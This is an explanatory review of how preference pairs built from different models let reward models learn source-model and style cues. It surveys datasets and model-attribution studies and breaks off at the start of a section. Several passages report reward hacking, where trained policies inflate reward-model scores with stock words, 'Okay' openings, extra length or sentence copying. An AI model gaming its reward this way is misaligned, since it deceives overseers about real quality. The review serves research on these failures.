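# Source-model and style cues in preference data built from different models

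## What is a preference pair, and what does a reward model learn from it?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between answers. Pretraining teaches a model to continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't teach it which of two plausible answers a reader would prefer. Developers therefore collect pairs of answers to the same question, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model toward the marked answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that programs that check the answer are now the standard source of reward for mathematics and code. Preferences remain useful for work such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can verify quality and no set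 of rules can fully describe it.

Language models usually write the answers in these pairs, and the two answers may come from different models that differ in their typical length, layout and phrasing. If one model supplies most of the preferred answers, a reward model can predict which answer is preferred either from the quality of the answers or from signs of which model wrote them.

### From prompt to label

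A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Nathan Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response credits Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the Rayleigh answer, and the training example contains only the prompt, the two responses and that choice.

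Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Ranking several responses gives many comparisons at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a full ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

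Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that "chosen" means only better than the alternative, so both responses may be right or both wrong. Annotators often grade the strength of their preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but training commonly reduces the grade to a choice between A and B. The label also omits the annotator's reason, so picking the Rayleigh answer for its physics leaves the same record as picking it for its confident tone.

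### The score and the loss

A reward model learns from preference pairs to give any response a single number, its score, which stands in for human preference. Researchers usually build one by taking an existing language model and attaching a small output layer that produces one number at the end of the response instead of predicting the next word. *OR Else* (2026), for instance, puts about a million trainable weights on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model, and fits them to 8,000 preference pairs.

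Nobody tells the reward model what the scores should be. It has only the labels, and the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the two:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague answer 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that the Rayleigh answer wins is 73%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the model gave to the response the annotator actually chose:

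loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

| Chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance that chosen wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the loss across the dataset, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. A pair has a strong effect on the weights when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and the effect shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows.

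The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73% and the same loss, so a score of 2.0 alone doesn't show whether an answer is good. The model can widen the difference using any property of the text that separates chosen from rejected responses.

### DPO and the policy

The policy is the language model that developers are trying to improve. They can use a reward model to improve its output in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common recent method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty,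 which grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of the model it started as. They do this partly to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise reward minus the KL penalty. That problem has an exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Running the equation backwards gives the reward that a given policy is already optimal for:

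implicit reward = β × log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula. So DPO can put the implicit reward straight into the same loss, on the same pairs, and train the policy directly.

If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 6 and lowered that of the rejected response by 4, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and −0.4. The gap is 1.0, and the predicted probability that the chosen response wins is again 73%. Changes of −5 and −15 would give the same gap and the same loss, but the policy would be less likely to write the chosen response than before training. Lambert treats this as one of DPO's subtler risks in *Lecture 6* of the same course.

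Each DPO step acts on the probability of the whole text, so it pushes up the opening pleasantry and bullet marks of a chosen response as much as its facts.

### When two models write the two answers

A same-model pair is a preference pair whose two responses come from one model. In Ziegler and colleagues' basic procedure, one model wrote all four candidate texts for each comparison, though some later comparisons included texts from both the original model and the policy in training. Rafailov and colleagues also describe the two responses as samples from the model that training starts from, but they add that in practice people would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses another model may have written. Lambert notes that popular public datasets pool answers from many models, and argues for data from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in their writing patterns.

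The source model of a response is the language model that wrote it, and a cross-model pair is a preference pair whose two responses have different source models. Here is an invented one. The prompt is "How do I stop my cast-iron pan from rusting?" A large commercial model wrote the chosen response:

> Great question! Cast iron rusts when bare metal stays wet. Here's how to protect it:
>
> 1. **Dry it fully.** Towel it off, then warm it on the stove for a minute or two.
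> 2. **Oil it lightly.** Rub in a thin film of vegetable oil while the pan is still warm.
> 3. **Store it dry.** Keep it somewhere airy, with the lid off.
>
> If rust has already appeared, scrub it away and re-season the pan. Let me know if you'd like instructions!

A small open model wrote the rejected one:

> Dry it right after you wash it and wipe on a little oil.

A reader might well prefer the long answer, and for decent reasons. But a learner that sees only the two texts and the label could latch on to any of these:

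- the extra content, meaning the cause of rust, the storage advice and the remedy for a pan that has already rusted
- length, about 80 words against 13
- the numbered list and the bold text
- "Great question!" at the top and the offer of more help at the bottom
- subtler regularities of word choice and punctuation that no annotator would notice but that recur across the commercial model's answers

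A style cue is a surface feature such as length, lists, bold text, headers or stock phrases. A source cue is any feature of the text that reveals its source model, whether or not it affects quality. A style cue such as bold text is also a source cue only if one of the models uses it more than the other. A factual mistake typical of small models is a source cue but not a style cue. A company's house style is the recognisable mix of style cues that its models share.

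### What "spurious" means

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not make a response better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features of the response are known. The bold type in the pan answer is spurious if removing it, with every sentence unchanged, does not make the answer worse, however often bold type appears in chosen responses.

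In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of DPO that divides a response's features into core features, which the preference depends on, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. The gap between two responses' implicit rewards is then the sum of a core contribution and a spurious contribution, and increasing either one lowers the loss.

Real features rarely fit neatly into one category. Length often goes along with completeness, since covering the already-rusted pan takes extra words, but padding also makes an answer longer without improving it. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their two-way split may count such a feature as relevant when it partly reflects quality. Formatting is also hard to classify. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert compares versions of the same open model from before and after preference training. Asked what RLHF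 is, the earlier version answers in plain paragraphs, while the later one gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points and bold headings. Lambert thinks style is a real part of what people value in an answer. That seems right for a reader scanning a long explanation, but much less so for someone who asked about a pan.

A feature can also mislead a reward model when annotators use it as a reasonable sign of quality. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 human comparisons, and it became what they called a "smart copier", mostly copying whole sentences from the source text. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the labellers' instructions penalised inaccuracy. But the researchers suspected that some labellers were also checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the labels rewarded copying as well as accuracy.

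### Reward hacking

A spurious feature in a reward model does limited damage while the model only ranks existing answers. It does more damage when a policy trains against the scores, because the policy can keep producing more of the feature as long as that raises its score. Such reward hacking raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its own task, whereas a reward-hacking policy scores higher on both new and old prompts, but the score no longer measures what it used to.

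Baldo and colleagues ran the experiment on two tasks and used an outside benchmark to estimate real quality. In creative writing, the reward model's score kept rising through training, while the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In clinical counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that most of them now do. Both reward models had learned from human judgments, so this kind of failure can occur without cross-model pairs.

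Developers of new models still run into reward models that prefer longer responses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO training in which the reward model is a language model that compares two answers and gives a verdict. The developers subtracted a length penalty to counter its preference for longer responses. Even so, quality in an early version of the training recipe peaked and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model.

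When the two responses in a preference pair come from different models, a reward model or DPO policy may also exploit the style of one model's writing. How much does it learn to judge the answers, and how much does it learn to recognise their source? If it learns to recognise the source, how does that affect the trained policy, and can changes to the data or the loss correct the problem?

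## Which open preference datasets pair responses from different models?

Most popular open preference datasets pair responses from different models, but they vary widely in how closely the preference label tracks the source model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sorts training datasets by whether people or language models did the labelling. For source cues, it matters at least as much who wrote the two responses and whether anyone compared them.

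*DCRM* (2025) compares two ways of labelling the same pairs of responses from two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B. In one dataset, a reward model picked the better response in each pair. The other used stronger-over-weaker labelling, which always marks the stronger model's response (here Gemma's) as chosen without judging the individual responses. Recognising Gemma's writing is therefore enough to get every label right in the second dataset, but in the first it helps only to the extent that the reward model tends to prefer Gemma's responses.

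### Orca DPO pairs

Among public datasets, Intel's Orca DPO pairs are the extreme case of pairing responses from different models. Intel took the questions and chosen responses from OpenOrca, a public collection of prompts with answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Practitioners usually attribute the rejected responses to a 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Intel used DPO on these pairs to train *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, a seven-billion-parameter chat model.

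The dataset's columns don't identify which model wrote each response. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling software company Argilla, lists 12,859 pairs and four columns: system prompt, question, chosen and rejected. *Preference Packing* (2026), which uses these pairs in its experiments, describes them as built with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would account for only the chosen responses.

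Argilla suspected that the GPT answer was not always the better one, so it had GPT-4 Turbo rate both responses in every pair, in shuffled order. The judge rated the supposedly weaker response higher in about 2,000 pairs and scored another 4,000 as ties. It agreed with Intel's rule in the remaining 6,900 or so, a little over half of the total. Excluding ties, the GPT response won about 77% of pairs. The judge was also a GPT-4 model, so if it favours its own family's writing, the real figure is lower.

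Argilla then dropped ties, pairs whose winner scored below 8, and questions that overlapped with a school mathematics benchmark. Argilla reports that a model trained on the remaining 5,922 pairs did better than the same model trained on all 12,859.

### Many models and a separate judge

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* with answers from 17 models: three commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard), ten from the Llama series and four other open models. For each of 63,967 prompts, they picked four different models at random, so every pair compares answers from different models. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield 340,025 pairs.

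To reduce the risk that a model trained on the data would confuse one family's style with quality, the team included several sizes and versions within the same family. A Llama 2 answer may come from the 7-billion, 13-billion or 70-billion-parameter model, so Llama 2 answers should win some comparisons and lose others while sounding much the same.

This worked only in part. When Cui and colleagues averaged the scores by model, the GPT models ranked highest on all four aspects, and larger models generally beat smaller ones. GPT-4 did not always favour its own answers. On a question about the best time to take vitamin D, it scored down both its own answer and one from the open model Falcon because they lacked detail. The random draw also weakens the link between the label and any one company, since only three of the 17 models are commercial and about 42% of prompts have answers only from open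 models. Among the open models, though, size still predicts the label.

Nectar was built in a similar way on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, from models including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each set of seven responses gives 21 pairs, for a total of 3.8 million comparisons. GPT-4 ranked the responses, so here too it judged some of its own answers.

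Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site records which models answered so that it can rank them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on a release of about 55,000 of these votes, leaving out the ties. The stronger model need not win a given vote, but it will win more often than not, because the site uses the votes to decide which model is stronger.

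The French government now runs its own arena, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes the weaknesses of such votes. Some visitors may not read both answers carefully before voting. Longer, more confident or more emoji-heavy answers may win even when their information is no better, and a model that responds quickly may seem more reliable. The paper concludes that stylistic bias is hard to separate from users' real preferences.

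### One model or one family

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) dataset is the usual contrast to datasets that pair different models. Its helpful portion has 118,263 pairs, all labelled by people, according to a table compiled by Cui and colleagues. According to Shen and colleagues, both responses in a pair come from language models of the same family. They may still come from different versions, and a newer version could regularly beat an older one. But two versions of one company's assistant are far more alike in style than GPT-4 and a small Llama.

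Shen and colleagues measured how similar the paired responses are by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each response's meaning. HH-RLHF had many more near-matching pairs than UltraFeedback.

Llama-family models wrote the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Shen and colleagues used a version with about 30,000 pairs. BeaverTails, another safety dataset, also draws its responses from one model family.

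### Mixtures that lose track of the source

Developers often pool these datasets, and information about the source can be lost. One example is the preference mix for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) count 272,898 pairs from more than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback and WildChat. A range of open and frontier models wrote the responses. The mix includes pairs from earlier mixtures with no metadata for individual samples, which they describe as an obstacle to close analysis. To find out how often a given model's responses are preferred in Tülu 3's data, a researcher would first have to trace the pairs to their sources.

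| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the responses | Who picked the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca DPO pairs | 12,859 pairs | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 against, reportedly, a 13B Llama | Nobody; the GPT answer always wins |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 pairs | Four of 17 models per prompt | GPT-4 |
| Nectar | 3.8 million comparisons | Seven responses per prompt, some by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Chatbot Arena release | About 55,000 votes | Two models per vote | Website visitors |
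| Tülu 3 preference mix | 272,898 pairs | Many open and frontier models | Varies by component |
| HH-RLHF, helpful portion | 118,263 pairs | One family of Anthropic models | Human annotators |

### Why builders mix models

Cui and colleagues collected answers from a pool of models because several answers from one model to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow before it answered, to vary the answers further.

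Human comparisons are slow and expensive, which Cui and colleagues name as the main reason open developers had so little preference data. A developer who already has answers from two models of known rank can label the stronger model's answer as preferred, without paying even for an AI judge. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) paired GPT-4's answers with those of InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, and used the pairs to train Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO. This brought a significant gain on both chat evaluations, whereas further ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT-4 answers alone had brought no significant gain on one of them.

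Answers from commercial models carry legal restrictions. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* (Zhu, 2023), the card for a model trained on Nectar, limits the dataset to non-commercial use and subjects it to OpenAI's terms for generated data.

The remaining reason to pair different models is contrast. People agree less about which response is better when the two are close in quality, so a wide gap should give cleaner labels. It is less clear whether the reward model benefits. Shen and colleagues compared reward models trained on dissimilar pairs to ones trained on the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference for models with one billion or more, which weakens the case for choosing very different models just for contrast.

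### What audits found about the labels

Djuhera and colleagues audited five open datasets: the Tülu 3 mix, UltraFeedback, the mixture orpo-dpo-mix-40k, the human-scored HelpSteer2 and a set of code pairs. They scored every pair with a separate reward model. In the first four datasets, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from pairs whose responses are nearly identical. In UltraFeedback, for instance, GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses the same score, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary.

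The reward model used to check the labels had itself been trained on a mixture of preference datasets. If those datasets favour the style of certain source models, it could agree with a label because of style rather than quality. A second reward model gave similar results, but that helps only if its training data had a different bias. The 20–30% disagreement is therefore a sign of noisy labels, but the agreement on the rest is weaker evidence that those labels reflect quality.

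The code dataset did better on this check, but it does contain a style cue. In some pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments.

Direct comparisons with people's judgments are rarer. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from evaluation sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers, because ties were allowed. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, between 55% and 58%, so GPT-4's labels are about as good as a single student's, but neither are very reliable.

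Noise at this level doesn't stop a reward model from learning. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of training pairs, and the resulting models still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Reward models learn patterns that hold on average, so if one source model wins most of its comparisons, a minority of exceptions may not keep the reward model from learning to favor that source.

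Cleaning does appear to help. Djuhera and colleagues assembled a mixture of about 190,000 pairs from all five datasets, keeping only those where the reward model agreed with the label. They also filtered by prompt quality and task type. After DPO on this mixture, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 with the Tülu 3 mix, even though the new mixture is 30% smaller. They found that no single filter was enough to produce the gain, so it can't be attributed to better labels alone.

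### Length gaps

The length gap between chosen and rejected responses varies widely between datasets. *BA-DPO* (2026) examined MultiPref, in which several people judge each pair. Excluding ties, which made up 26% of judgments, left 30,847. In 58.7% of these, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and annotators preferred the longer one 73% of the time.

By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports similar average lengths for chosen and rejected responses in its human-preference data, at 956 and 940 characters, and finds that length alone could not tell them apart. These averages aren't directly comparable with the 73% win rate in lopsided pairs, because long winners and long losers cancel out in an average. Still, a 16-character average gap gives a learner almost nothing to exploit compared with a 73% win rate.

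Some of the extra length may well be deserved. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models on long answers, the rejected responses are more often short. The paper argues that this need not mean a bias toward wordiness, because a detailed answer to a request for long-form writing often contains more useful information. The labels also line up with the source models, even though language models judged the answers one by one. Many of the chosen responses come from proprietary models, while the rejected ones come mostly from smaller models.

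### What is still in use

The datasets from 2023 are now used mainly as parts of later mixtures. UltraFeedback is in the Tülu 3 mix and supplies the largest share of orpo-dpo-mix-40k. *Advanced Natural-based interaction for the ITAlian language* (2024), which used orpo-dpo-mix-40k to train an Italian chat model, lists 22,799 pairs from a cleaned UltraFeedback and 2,299 from Argilla's relabelled Orca pairs. The curators of orpo-dpo-mix-40k also filtered out "GPT-isms", phrases characteristic of OpenAI's models. This removes one kind of source cue but doesn't change which models wrote the responses.

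Newer human-labelled datasets include PRISM and Community Alignment, which sample opinion across countries. Developers also still label a stronger model's response as preferred over a weaker model's, and Ai2 returned to this method for Olmo 3, its fully open model of late 2025.

Other developers now generate both responses themselves. For *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a Japanese team sampled four answers per prompt from the model they were about to train with DPO. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers, and the team paired the best with the worst. They also discarded any pair in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the other. A filter like that would remove more than half the judgments in MultiPref.

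## Can the source model be identified from a response's text alone?

A response's text is usually enough to identify its source model, and identification is very reliable when the text is a free-form answer to a question and the candidate models come from different companies. Researchers test this by sending the same prompts to several models and collecting thousands of responses from each. They train a classifier on most of the responses to predict the source model, then measure its accuracy on the rest. If all the models wrote alike, accuracy would match chance, which is 20% with five candidates and 50% with two. Using the same prompts for every model prevents the classifier from identifying a model by the topics it was asked about.

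Researchers usually build the classifier like a reward model, except that its output layer predicts the response's author instead of a score.

### Telling models and families apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) wrote a response. They fine-tuned LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn text into embeddings, on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time. With only two candidates, accuracy ranged from 97.2% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek) to 99.9% (Gemini and DeepSeek). The two-way figures are more relevant to a preference pair, which has at most two source models.

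Accuracy in identifying the source was 96.3% for four small open chat models from different companies (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), where chance is 25%. It was 87.3% for their base versions, which had not been trained as assistants. The base models continued web pages instead of answering questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that training a model as an assistant makes its writing more distinctive.

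Models from the same family are harder to separate. Sun and colleagues took four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and their classifier reached 59.8%, against 25% by chance. Among pairs, the 14-billion and 72-billion models were easiest to tell apart (85.5%) and the 14-billion and 32-billion models hardest (63.1%, against 50% by chance). Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, got 61% to 72% on pairs of Llama models, and a change of generation was often easier to detect than a change of size. Mixing several sizes of one family in a dataset, as UltraFeedback does, therefore greatly weakens the cue but does not remove it.

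As a control, Sun and colleagues also tried to distinguish responses that one Llama model had written under different sampling settings, which are rules for choosing each next word. Accuracy on pairs of settings was between 50% and 60%, so the classifier was mostly detecting the model rather than the settings.

### Which features carry the signal

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues removed or rewrote part of the information in every response and trained a new classifier on the altered responses. In the word-shuffling test, "dry it right after you wash it" might become "wash right it you dry after it".

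| What the classifier received | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four small open chat models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Words only, no punctuation or markdown | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Markdown only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
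| Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Most of the information that identifies the source model is in its word choice. The classifier still identifies the model almost nine times in ten after a response's words are shuffled, which removes most other cues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models. GPT-4o favoured the stock phrases "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

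The opening of a response is especially useful for identifying its source model. Given only the first token, the classifier was right about half the time for both groups of chat models. Its accuracy rose with more text and levelled off at around 256 tokens. The rest of the response also helps. When Modarres and colleagues cut words from the beginning and end of every response, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 76.1%.

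Layout alone identifies a chat model about three times in four. Many of Claude's responses, for instance, had no bold text or headers, which the other models used more often. But removing these style cues doesn't prevent identification. When Sun and colleagues told the four small open models to write plain text without lists or bold, the classifier still reached 91.4%. With a limit of one paragraph and 100 words, it reached 93.0%. Stripping the markdown from a preference dataset or matching the lengths of its responses would therefore leave most of the source cue in place.

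It is harder to tell how much of the signal lies in meaning. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase and translate the responses, and concluded from the small loss of accuracy that the models also differ in what they write about a given prompt. They are probably right, since accuracy was 58% even on the summaries. But paraphrases also preserve features other than meaning. Modarres and colleagues tested this with one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. One of their classifiers used only length, layout, punctuation and repetition. It scored 52.4% on the original responses and 48.1% on full paraphrases, so the paraphrasing had left most of these features intact.

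They then combined the two treatments by paraphrasing every response, trimming its ends, and removing formatting, capital letters and punctuation. This removes nearly every cue a reader could point to, but a classifier that used all their features still scored 55.9%, more than four times chance.

### What simple classifiers achieve

Much of this can be done without large neural networks. Sun and colleagues also tried TF-IDF, a decades-old method that counts the words and two-word phrases in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. A linear classifier using these weighted counts identified which of the five chat models wrote a text 85.5% of the time.

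An earlier study, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024), used a similar approach. It trained a classifier with gradient boosting, a decision-tree method, on counts of n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words, characters or parts of speech. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.94 on texts by people, ChatGPT and Flan-T5 (an older Google model), and 0.91 with Claude in place of Flan-T5. F1 combines how many of an author's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it attributes a text to that author, and a perfect score is 1.

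Simple methods do worse as the number of candidates grows. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) collected about three million texts from 12 models and added human essays, making 13 possible authors. A classifier using only word counts was right 54% of the time, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, was right 71% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. Most errors confused closely related models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

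A preference pair is a much easier case, since it has only two responses, often from very different models. Even a reward model that had learned little more than word frequencies could probably tell GPT-4's responses from those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama.

### Why light editing leaves a fainter trace

Accuracy at identifying the source model drops sharply when the model has edited someone else's text. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) had models from four companies polish 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. One prompt asked only for a revision, while a longer one asked the model to act as a professional academic editor. The study then trained classifiers to identify which model had edited each abstract.

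Classifiers identified which of four recent models (GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) wrote a response with 57% to 66% accuracy, depending on the classifier and the prompt. Accuracy was around 80% to 90% for most pairs of models, but only 59% to 77% for DeepSeek and Claude. Older models from the same companies were easier to tell apart, with 69% to 79% accuracy when classifying all four.

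A model answering a question freely chooses the content, the order of the points, the layout, the opening and every word, whereas a model polishing an abstract only replaces some of the human author's wording. The words it keeps don't help the classifier, because they are the same whichever model did the editing. Geng and colleagues also required plain text, which removed the layout cues.

Modarres and colleagues found the same pattern across types of request. Their classifier identified the correct model out of eight for 95.3% of responses to requests for advice or an argument, 87.8% of creative pieces and 84.7% of explanations, but only 35.9% of rewrites and 39.4% of responses that combined supplied sources. Each type had only 40 prompts, but the gap is too large for the small sample to explain.

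Geng and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be lower on recent models because models are starting to write more alike. Another possible explanation is that the recent models edit more lightly. The abstracts they polished shared more words with the originals, which leaves fewer changes for a classifier to use. Stronger classifiers were also available. In a separate seven-way test that included the human originals, LLM2vec scored 72.6%, while the older language models used for the four-way results scored between 56% and 61%.

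The 60% figure therefore applies to polished abstracts and is weak evidence about most preference data, where models answer open questions. Within a preference dataset, though, the source cue should be weaker for prompts that ask for a correction or rewrite than for those that ask for advice.

### New topics, new prompts and new versions

Classifiers can usually identify the source model even on collections of prompts they didn't train on. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on responses to one collection of prompts and tested them on three others, including two made up of real users' conversations, and accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%. Modarres and colleagues held out each of four prompt collections in turn and got an average accuracy of 75.5%, with the lowest scores on the collections least like the rest. Accuracy drops more when the language changes. A classifier trained on English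 responses scored only 39% on Chinese ones.

New model versions are a bigger obstacle. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and tested them on three later versions of each. The responses were all plain prose of about 90 to 220 words, so the classifiers could not use layout. They tested a version of Sun and colleagues' classifier and their own method, which adapts one language model separately to each family's writing and then checks which adaptation gives a new text the highest probability.

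| Test texts (chance 20%) | Sun and colleagues' method | Ko and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Same topics, same versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New topics and prompts | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Later versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New topics, new prompts and later versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

McGovern and colleagues had found something similar in the simpler task of telling human-written from machine-written text. Their classifier did about as well on new topics, but it missed many more machine-written texts when they came from a model not in its training data.

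The drop on later versions matters more after a reward model is trained than during training. The training pairs come from a fixed set of models, but the reward model then scores a new policy whose writing may only partly resemble theirs. The 72% on later versions is still far above chance, so a family's habits do carry over from one version to the next.

### Current frontier models

The classifiers described so far were all trained on labelled examples, but the strongest models of late 2026 can name the developer without them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They gave five models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without providing a list of candidates, examples or web access.

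Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for at least 97.5% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They did far worse on texts from the other eight developers, where Fable 5.2 was right 35% of the time and Argon 12%. All three attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, which may be a sign of copying. Other models were less accurate on the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with GPT-6.1 Sol naming the right developer for 59% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 29%.

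Naming the exact model was much harder. Fable 5.2 named it correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same developer. This fits Ko and colleagues' result, since a model family's general style persists while the details change with each version.

The models also gave reasons for their answers, and these reasons largely agreed. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and a missing comma before the last item in a list. They associated Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives, clichés and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. A model's explanation may not reflect what drove its answer, but several of these habits are easy to check in the texts.

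### What this means for reward models

A reward model receives the full text of each response, as these classifiers do, and developers often build it on a more capable language model than BERT. With stronger-over-weaker labelling, a reward model that identified the source model 99% of the time could get 99% of the labels right.

The classifiers were trained on labels naming the source model, while a reward model learns only from which response was chosen. The classifiers' accuracy therefore doesn't show that a reward model relies on features that identify the source. Testing this requires experiments on reward models.

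## Why would preference training reward the source model instead of quality?

In cross-model pairs, recognising the source model can produce much of the score gap that lowers the Bradley-Terry loss.

### A reward with a source flag

Suppose a dataset pairs responses from two models, A and B, and a reward model can compute only this:

reward = a × quality + b × flag

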